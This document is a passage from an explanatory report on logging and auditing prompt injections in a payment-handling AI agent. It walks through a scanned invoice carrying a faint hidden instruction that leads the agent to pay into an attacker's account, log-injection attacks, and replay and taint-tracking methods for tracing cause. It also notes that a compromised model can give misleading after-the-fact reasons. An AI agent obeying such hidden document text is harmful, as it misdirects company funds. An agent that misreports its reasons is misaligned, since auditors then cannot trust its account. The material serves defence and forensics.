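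The version of an image that the model read needs a hash and a stored copy separate from the original's, because resizing can reveal words that were not legible in the original, as Trail of Bits demonstrated. Recreating the resized image later would require the same software with the same settings. Reducing the sampling rate of a recording can also remove evidence. Audio sampled 16,000 times a second can only hold frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, so a company that archives a reduced copy may lose the sound that steered the model.

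The rule field is useful when a rule turns out to be wrong. Suppose a developer discovers that version 11 of the rules trusted everything the OCR tool returned. Because each record includes the version number, the company can find every text that the faulty rule labelled and every payment that used one of those texts.

For the voicemail, the log records a time span, such as 0:41 to 0:52, instead of a page region. The speaker field might contain "unknown caller, no voice comparison". When the system names a speaker, the record should include the basis for the name, such as a separate track from a logged-in account or a program's guess from a mixed recording.

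Endorsement and later use differ from the other fields because they concern events after the extraction. If nobody may edit old entries, the application has to write new ones that refer back. The invoice could produce these:

| Entry | Event | Refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50118 | An isolated model takes the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from the text | 50117 | Three untrusted variables |
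| 50119 | The planning model requests a payment; its context holds the employee's request and the variables' names | 50118 and the employee's request, 50109 | Trusted decision, untrusted amount and account |
| 50120 | The application checks the call against the payment policy, version 8 | 50119 | Blocked, because the account must be trusted |
| 50121 | The employee phones the supplier on the number in the company's records | 50118 and 50120 | No endorsement; payment cancelled |

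These links show which content went into each step, but not whether it justified the step. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on recording what agents do, distinguishes links that show what went into a step from links that show what justified it. A false note in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting it. If the supplier had confirmed the new account by phone, the account number would still have come from the scan, but the call would be the reason for paying into that account. The log should link the payment separately to the scan as its source and the call as its justification.

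### Logging the native route

When a model takes in a picture or sound directly, there is no extracted text to store. The log must instead contain the exact picture or sound the application sent, the rest of the context in order, the model's name and version, its settings, its output and the label on the whole context. The log needs the output because running the model again may produce a different answer. Some providers let developers fix a seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, but according to OpenTelemetry's conventions for logging AI systems, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely".

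An application can send a picture as raw data, as the ID of a file already uploaded, or as a web address. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util*, the documentation of a Python logging package, describes a message format for each. All three formats record the file format and whether the content is an image, video or audio, but none has a field for a hash. The missing hash matters most for web addresses, because the file at an address can change later. The application should therefore download the file itself, send that copy and log its hash.

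Since the provider may shrink an oversized picture, the application should resize it before sending and log the resized copy.

The company might run OCR on the stored pictures later so that staff can search them. The record should mark this text as produced afterwards, because the model never received it and may have read the picture differently. An empty OCR result is also worth logging, but it doesn't prove that the picture contained no injected instructions.

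For live speech, the company would need to log the sound as the software received it, after any noise reduction. The record should also include the logged-in session and whether the user was holding down a talk button. Even then, the record can only link the whole picture or recording to the whole output.

### Logs as a second way in

The logged text still contains any request a stranger put in the image or audio, so it must keep the source's trust label. Without the label, an employee who searches the log for a supplier's name and finds a sentence about the supplier's new bank may mistake it for a colleague's note.

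AI tools that search and summarise logs are also exposed. Such a tool receives the request as part of its context, and it may be able to do things the accounts assistant can't, such as restart a service or change its settings. An instruction that the accounts assistant never followed could therefore work weeks later on another agent. This is an inference from how language models process text, not a measured result.

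Ordinary software has had a related weakness for decades. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes programs that copy outside input into a log without neutralising special characters. In its example, a program expects a number and logs any input it cannot read as one. An attacker submits text containing line breaks, which adds a false line to the log recording that a user logged out. OpenSSF's *CWE-117*, a guide from an open-source security foundation, describes a crafted username that makes failed logins appear successful.

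Attackers can use false log entries to cover their tracks or blame somebody else. MITRE adds that attackers can also corrupt the log's format so that software can no longer process it, or exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

Extracted text is especially likely to create false entries in a log that treats each line as an entry, because nearly every page contains line breaks. An ordinary 40-line invoice would become 40 entries, and an attacker could add a line formatted like a provenance record with a trusted label.

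The application should log every character of the extracted text, because a hostile passage is evidence. It should escape special characters, which means replacing them with codes that don't affect the log's structure. In JSON, a line break inside a value becomes a backslash followed by the letter n, so it can't start a new entry. A quotation mark gets a backslash in front of it, so it can't end the value early. MITRE's recommendation to accept only input that matches a strict specification works for page numbers and confidence scores, but applying it to the extracted text would keep the hostile passage out of the log.

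A standard JSON library escapes special characters automatically, while a developer who joins strings by hand will eventually miss a case. MITRE also advises specifying the character encoding, because a program that uses a different one may treat harmless bytes as special. It rates automated source code analysis as highly effective at finding places where outside input reaches a log unescaped. That input includes the sender's file name and the email's subject line as well as the extracted text.

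Escaping protects the program that splits the log into entries, but the page where staff read the log needs its own protection. OpenSSF warns that a vulnerable web application can run scripts contained in the logs it displays. The page should therefore show extracted text as plain text, without formatting, working links or external images. Loading an external image can send information to whoever runs the server hosting it, which is how Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's Mac app leaked conversations. The page should also make invisible characters visible and show the source and trust label beside the text.

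Escaping the extracted text doesn't protect an AI tool that reads the log, because a language model can read an escaped sentence about as easily as an ordinary one. The tool that fetches log entries should label each field separately, marking the time and entry number as trusted and the extracted text as untrusted. The application can then hide the untrusted fields from any model that has tools. Many questions about a log, such as how many payments the policy blocked last week, can be answered without the extracted text.

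### A ledger of source and trust

*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Almutairi and Abdel Moaty, 2025) proposes a shared ledger that tracks content through a system of several agents. One program checks incoming text and rewrites or removes suspicious passages. Another runs OCR on images, reads their metadata, checks small patches for anomalies and blurs the suspicious ones. For each passage or patch, the ledger stores its source type, modality (text or image), trust score and position, along with a short hash of its content.

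The ledger also records which pieces influenced later outputs. A third program checks the ledger before an output reaches another agent or a tool, and has the model generate a new answer if content with a low score contributed significantly to the output.

The complete system detected 94% of injections, compared with 66% for safety fine-tuning, 61% for output filtering and 52% for keyword filtering. A measure of low-trust content's influence on the output fell from 0.24 to 0.07. Accuracy on harmless tasks was 96%, compared with 94% for a single vision-language model.

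These figures are hard to interpret because Syed and colleagues don't name the test set or say how many examples it had. They report no attacks designed to get around the system and don't cover audio. They also tested all the parts together, so the results don't show what the ledger contributed. They claim "provable safety", but that term is too strong for a system that missed 6% of attacks.

The trust score comes from a classifier that estimates whether a passage is an injection, so the score doesn't depend on who wrote the passage. The ledger also stores the type of source, so a company could adopt the ledger's structure and set the trust label from that field instead.

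The influence records also have a practical problem. Syed and colleagues derive them from the model's attention or from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. But they use GPT-4o-mini, among other models, through OpenAI's API, which doesn't give developers access to either, and they don't explain how they handled this.

The prototype stores hashes instead of the content, so it doesn't retain sensitive information word for word. An investigator could confirm that a suspected passage went through the system but couldn't discover an unknown one. The prototype keeps its ledger in Redis, an in-memory database. That suits quick checks during a task, but an audit log needs storage that reliably survives a restart.

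### What the existing standards can express

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards body W3C, is a general model for describing where data came from. Its three basic elements are entities, activities and agents. An "agent" here means whoever bears responsibility for something, not an AI agent. In the invoice example, the scan and the extracted text are entities, the OCR run is an activity, and the company that ran it is an agent. A derivation links the text to the scan.

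W3C treats trustworthiness as something people assess from provenance information. A company that uses PROV-DM would therefore have to define its own attributes for the trust label and the rule that set it.

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the data that software reports about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI give fields common names so that different tools can read the same log. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the model requested and the model that answered, the input and output messages, and the name, input values and result of each tool call. It has no field for a trust label or for linking a text to the file it came from. The score it lists for retrieved documents measures relevance, not trust.

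In the Python package, an ordinary text item has only two fields, content and type, so a supplier's words pasted into a user message look the same in the log as words the employee typed. A company can add its own fields, but it should also log which version of the conventions it follows. The conventions recently moved to a separate repository, and the software vendor TrueFoundry reports that they were still in development there on 21 August 2026, with no official release.

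According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, logging software should not record instructions, messages or outputs unless the developer turns this on, because they are sensitive and often large. Recording the input values of tool calls is also optional. From a default log, an investigator could learn that the accounts assistant used its payment tool at 09:15 but not how much it paid or to which account.

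For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content outside the log and logging a reference to it. In April 2026, its conventions still listed a common format for these references as future work.

OpenTelemetry's tools also prioritize keeping the application running over keeping a complete log. The Python package drops new uploads when its queue is full (20 by default), and it catches upload errors so that they never interrupt the application. That is sensible for measuring response times, where a few missing entries do no harm. But an agent that makes payments should write the record first and refuse to pay if the write fails.

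### Detecting changes to the log

A criminal who gets a payment approved has a reason to edit the log, and so does an employee who approved it carelessly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering. They selected the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

The first protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. The application's account should not have permission to lift this restriction. Otherwise, an attacker who gains control of a file tool through an injection could erase the evidence.

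The second is a hash chain, in which every entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(e_i ‖ h_{i−1})

Here e_i is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means concatenation. If somebody changes entry 50117, its hash no longer matches. If they correct that hash, the hash of entry 50118 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

An intruder who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute the hash chain from there, or delete the latest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid. The company should therefore regularly send the newest hash to a system that the log's administrators don't control, perhaps one run by its auditor. If it sends one every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without contradicting a saved hash.

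A hash chain can show that a log entry has not changed, but not that it was correct. If an application wrongly labels a stranger's scan as trusted, the entry recording that label will still pass verification.

### Access, retention and privacy

The evidence store holds bank details, signatures and voices that most staff don't need to see. Keeping it separate from the log lets the company set different permissions for each, which is one reason OpenTelemetry recommends external storage. Staff who monitor the agent can work from entry numbers, labels, rules and the results of policy checks. Opening a scan or recording should require a stated reason and create its own log entry.

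Hashes can also leak information. A six-digit amount has only a million possible values, so an ordinary computer can hash all of them in about a second and compare the results with the log. Adding a long random value to the amount before hashing prevents this, as long as the company stores the random value with the protected content and not in the log.

Storing only hashes made with random values in the chain also makes it easier to delete personal data when the company must, even though nobody may edit the log. The company can delete an invoice and its random value from the evidence store. The chain remains valid, and nobody can recover the invoice from it.

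Voicemail needs more care than invoices because a recording may capture other people in the room, and a thief could use it to clone the caller's voice. Keeping only the transcript would reduce these risks, but then nobody could check whether the transcriber had added a sentence or whether a second person had spoken. A reasonable compromise is to delete most recordings after a fixed period and keep only those linked to a blocked or disputed payment for longer. The speaker field needs only a name or an account number, not a voice sample.

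The retention period shouldn't be too short, because companies often discover payment fraud only when the real supplier asks for its money. If an invoice is due in 30 days and the supplier sends its first reminder two weeks after the due date, a company that keeps evidence for only a month will already have deleted it.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk AI systems, and three of its articles are relevant to the records described here. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must meet this requirement.

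Article 19 also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The minimum is six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. According to a guide from the aai-institute, paragraph 6 requires them, too, to keep logs for at least six months, subject to other legal requirements.

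None of these duties applied as of October 2026. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by EU safety law. All three articles are in the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which have their own application dates in the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

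An agent that only pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk, since paying bills is not among those fields. An agent that ranks job applicants from their scanned CVs is probably high-risk, so its provider and the employers who use it would have to keep logs. The three articles don't require trust labels for either agent, so a company that wants its logs to show who could have written an extracted sentence has to add that information itself.

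## How can an auditor trace an injection afterwards?

Suppose the accounts assistant runs without a policy check. The application still labels and logs everything, but the planning model reads the extracted text directly and nothing stops a payment. The agent pays €4,800 into the account named on the scanned invoice. Six weeks later the real supplier asks for its money, and the company hires an auditor to find out what happened.

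### From the payment back to the scan

The auditor works backwards from the payment, because it is the one event everyone knows was wrong. Each step relies on particular log fields.

| Step | Log fields | What the auditor could not conclude without them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Tool name, time and result | Whether the agent or an employee made the payment |
| Account number | Input values of the tool call | Whether the agent asked for this account or somebody changed it later |
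| Model step | Full context in order, model version, settings and output | Whether the number came from the scan, the employee or a stored note |
| Extracted text | Stored text and hash, extractor version, page region | Whether the OCR software misread or invented the number |
| Original scan | Stored file and hash, origin | Whether the file is the one the software read, and where it came from |

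The logged tool call contains the same account number as the bank statement, so the agent specified that account. The auditor then searches the model's context for the number. The employee's typed request doesn't contain it, and the supplier record the agent looked up gives the old account number. The new number appears only in the text extracted from the invoice.

The region field gives the location of the text as a strip at the foot of page 1. In the stored picture, that strip contains a request in pale grey text for the department to pay into a new account. The OCR software read the request correctly. If the company had kept only the extracted text, the auditor could not have ruled out that the software had output words that weren't on the page.

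The scan came from an outside email address with no confirmed owner, and the company has no record of where it was before that. Comparing it with the supplier's copy of the invoice would help show whether somebody altered a real invoice or forged the whole document.

An auditor who finds one hostile passage may not have found the whole injection, because an attacker can spread it over several items. *PromptLocate* (2025) describes a forensic test on product reviews in which one injection ran across three consecutive reviews. The investigator had to find all the contaminated reviews, because they can be traced to the users who posted them. In the accounts case, the auditor should also check the voicemail and every other item in the context that came from outside.

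### Presence and cause

The log now shows that the new account number was in a stranger's document and that the model received it. It does not yet show that the grey line caused the payment to go to that account, because a model may receive ten documents and use only one.

In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish several easily confused relations between a step and an item. A step "uses" an item if the software supplied the item to it. The step "depends on" the item if its input values would have been different without the item, and the item "triggers" the step if the step would not have happened without it. The employee's request triggered the payment, because she had asked the agent to process the invoice. It is still unclear whether the choice of account depended on the grey line.

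*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that only change the input values of a tool the task already needs. The second kind is generally harder to defend against. It is also harder to spot in a log, because the agent calls the same tools in the same order as it would without the attack.

Current logs can show which items an application supplied to each step, but usually not whether the output depended on them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain that dependence has to be inferred by replaying the run, removing items, inserting faults or tracking the flow of information, whereas the application can record what it supplied directly. More detailed logs don't solve this, because even a record of every token shows only what was present. They therefore recommend that a company that needs audits log each step and spend the rest of its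 budget on being able to replay runs and on judging consistently whether evidence supports a claim.

Nobody knows how complete today's logs are. The survey proposes measuring what share of real events and links a log contains, but no agreed measure exists, and the missing events and links are by definition unrecorded. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from evidence through tool calls and memory to recovery. Of the 71 works in the survey, 17 had not been peer reviewed.

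### Replaying the payment step

To test whether the suspect content caused the model's behaviour, the auditor rebuilds the context the model received, changes only that content and runs the model again. The test software records any payment the model requests but doesn't carry it out.

Everything else has to stay the same. If the agent repeats the whole task from the start, small differences in its early choices can add up and change the result for reasons unrelated to the invoice. AttriGuard, a live defence that replays each step before allowing a tool call, avoids this by keeping the agent's earlier actions word for word and changing only the outside material. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a snapshot taken after a tool returns its result and before the agent acts again. If a company saved such snapshots, an auditor could start the replay from one of them.

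An auditor learns more by deleting only the words that ask the department to use the new account number, and leaving the number itself on the invoice. Deleting the number would prove little, since a model is very unlikely to produce a number it never received. AttriGuard does something similar by automatically rewriting a command as a report of what the text states, while keeping the facts. A language model does the rewriting, so an auditor should check that it changed nothing else.

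Because a model's output varies, one run of each version is not enough. Suppose the auditor runs each 50 times, with these invented results:

| Context | Runs | Payments requested to the new account | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| Request deleted, number kept | 50 | 6 | 12% |

The difference is 76 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 63 to 89), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Five runs of each would have given much weaker evidence. If the new account had been chosen in four of the first five runs and one of the second five, randomly splitting those ten results into two groups of five would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in ten.

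The rates also give an estimate for the actual payment. Write p₁ for the rate with the request and p₀ for the rate without it. If the request never prevents a payment to the new account, the share of such payments that it caused is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.88 − 0.12) / 0.88 ≈ 86%

The auditor can say only that the request very probably caused the payment, because the agent sometimes chose the new account without being asked.

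Some researchers compare probabilities instead of counting runs. *CausalArmor* (2026) scores each item X in a context C by how much its removal changes the log-probability of an action Y:

Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

For the rates in the example, the score is about 2.0 with natural logarithms. According to *CausalArmor*, the score of the user's request collapses in a successful injection, while the score of one untrusted passage rises sharply. The pattern may be less clear when an attacker only redirects a payment the user wanted, because without her request there would probably be no payment. The method also needs the model's probabilities. Closed models do not expose these, as He and colleagues note, so an auditor may have to count runs anyway.

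AttriGuard's results suggest that replay can separate ordinary tool calls from injected ones. In tests with four models, none of the fixed attacks succeeded, and the agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks. Attackers who knew the defence and could adapt to it succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5. An auditor has more time than a live defence and can replay a single step many times.

These tests left out tasks in which the user had authorised the outside content to decide the action in question, and the audit has the same limit. If the employee had written "pay whatever account the invoice gives", the replay could produce exactly the same rates, even though the agent would have been following her instruction. Replays therefore cannot show whether the scan was allowed to determine the account, which depends on her request and the company's rules.

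### When two documents say the same thing

If the voicemail had also asked for payment into the new account, deleting the grey line alone might have changed nothing. Xu and colleagues warn of this problem with such tests. The auditor would then have to test four versions of the context: with both requests, with each one alone, and with neither. Ten suspect items would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, each run repeatedly.

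*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces this work by testing passages in groups. To find the five most influential passages among 200, it starts with ten groups of 20, keeps the five groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until single passages remain. It identified 89% of the malicious texts that one known attack had planted in a question-answering dataset. The passages were text, and the scores again require the model's probabilities.

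Testing passages one at a time can also fail in the opposite way. In an example from Wang, Zou and colleagues, one sentence says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie. An invoice that says "use the account we gave you by phone" and a voicemail that gives only a number would work together in the same way.

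### What can spoil a replay

Random variation in the model's output is the easiest problem to handle, because replaying the agent more times reduces the uncertainty. The auditor still has to decide beforehand what counts as the same result. For example, two payment requests count as the same if only the wording of their references differs, but not if the account numbers differ. He et al. found that a model may delay a call to a later step, so a replay that stops after one step could miss a payment the agent was about to request.

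A retired model is a more serious problem. The supplier complained six weeks after the model made the payment, and by then the provider may have withdrawn that version. *AttnTrace* (2025) assumes that an investigator without access to the original model can use an open one, such as Llama-3.1-8B, instead. This may help to locate a suspicious passage, but the replay then measures the substitute's behaviour. Ding and colleagues found with their altered pictures that models differ greatly in what steers them.

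When a system shrinks a scan before giving it directly to the model but logs only the full-size original, the auditor has to shrink it again. If the auditor uses different software, the new copy may lose words that the model could read or contain words that weren't visible to it.

Before removing the grey line, the auditor should check that the unedited context still produces the wrong payment. If it does so in none of 50 runs, the replay has probably not recreated the incident, and the auditor can't infer anything about the line's effect from seeing no wrong payments after removing it.

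### NeuroTaint

An auditor can replay one payment by hand, but a company may have thousands of runs to examine. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a program that reads an agent's log after the run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive tool calls. In security, "taint" means a mark on data from an untrusted source. The company lists which tools count as sources, such as the one that reads email, and which calls count as sensitive, such as payments.

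NeuroTaint builds a graph of the tool calls and of the outside content that reached them. It stores the marks alongside anything the agent writes to memory, so a path can continue in a later session. For each sensitive call, it compares the input values with the sources that could have reached the call:

1. It looks for a random marker that it attached to the source during the run.
2. It measures how many characters the two texts share in the same order.
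3. It compares their meaning, using vectors from a small language model.
4. It repeats that comparison on short pieces of the source, because a single hidden paragraph has little effect on the vector for a long page.

If no check finds a match, NeuroTaint uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call with neutral text in place of the source. The prompt that Cai and colleagues published has the model predict this without rerunning the agent, so the answer is weaker evidence than a replay. The confidence score is also the model's own estimate.

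The researchers built a test set, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 open-source agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios contain a true path from source to sensitive call. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 true paths and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%.

| Scenario | Correct results |
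|---|---|
| True path, copied wording | 60 of 60 |
| True path, small passage in a long source | 15 of 15 |
| True path, reworded over several steps | 35 of 42 |
| True path through memory or another agent | 28 of 30 |
| True path, source changed only the agent's decision | 37 of 40 |
| Other true paths | 12 of 13 |
| No true path, but source and call on the same topic | 0 of 14 |
| No true path, other scenarios | 184 of 186 |

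NeuroTaint got every same-topic scenario wrong. There were only a few, but they resemble the work of an accounts department, where many documents concern the same suppliers. Short values would probably also cause false links. At the researchers' usual threshold of 0.15, four shared characters would be enough to link a 22-character account number to a source, and two accounts at the same German bank share more than that.

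The precision may also be overstated. Cai and colleagues used a stricter threshold for similarity of meaning, 0.95 instead of 0.60, for what they call safe-control policies. If these policies cover the scenarios without a true path, as the name suggests, the choice of threshold relied on knowledge that an auditor wouldn't have.

The recall figure has a different weakness. It is measured against labels that describe how the researchers designed each scenario, not what happened in each run. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, recall fell to 54.7%. The researchers attribute this drop to attacks that the model stopped before any sensitive call, which should not count as missed paths.

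Cai and colleagues compare NeuroTaint with FIDES, which found 108 true paths and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a defence, because FIDES deliberately treats every untrusted input as a possible influence. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, possibly because the test didn't connect it to them properly.

NeuroTaint is more useful for tracing where a disputed account number came from than for finding which payments to dispute. Almost every payment the accounts assistant makes has a true path from an invoice, because the amount comes from the invoice, so a correct NeuroTaint result would not show that a payment was wrong.

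### Asking the agent for its reasons

The auditor could ask the agent why it paid into the new account. The answer might mention the grey line and save some searching, but it is weak evidence of the cause. A compromised model can produce a plausible justification afterwards, as He and colleagues warn. If the invoice is still in the context, the attacker's text can influence the explanation as well as the payment. Wang, Zou and colleagues found that injected instructions can also mislead a model into citing the wrong passages as its sources.

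The reasoning that some models write before they act has a similar limitation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues classify it as self-report because it is text the model produced rather than an observation of the computation behind the action. A model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a stored note it never mentions. The auditor can treat the agent's explanation as a lead and test it by replay.

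### A picture with no readable instruction

Suppose the agent had instead taken in a supplier's photograph of a damaged pallet directly, and altered pixels had steered it into approving a refund. The auditor would find an ordinary-looking photograph and an empty OCR result. The log could show that the photograph was in the context, but the auditor would have no sentence to search for or delete. NeuroTaint's comparisons require text, and Cai and colleagues exclude image-based attacks from their study.

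Replay is still possible if the company stored the exact picture the model received. The auditor could replace the picture with a copy that looks the same but has slightly different pixels, for instance after light compression. Removing the picture would be a poor test, because the damage it shows is a legitimate reason for a refund. If the agent approves the refund in 45 of 50 runs with the original and 5 of 50 with the copy, something other than the visible damage probably caused the difference. Repeating the comparison with a few ordinary photographs of damaged goods would show how much compression normally changes the agent's decisions.

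A small difference would not rule out tampering with the photograph, because the altered pattern might survive compression. A substitute model is also less useful for testing pixel changes than written instructions, since pixel changes made for one model often have little effect on another. Even a clear difference would show only that fine detail in the picture affected the decision. The auditor still would not know what the attacker wanted the agent to do, or whether the supplier or somebody else altered the file.
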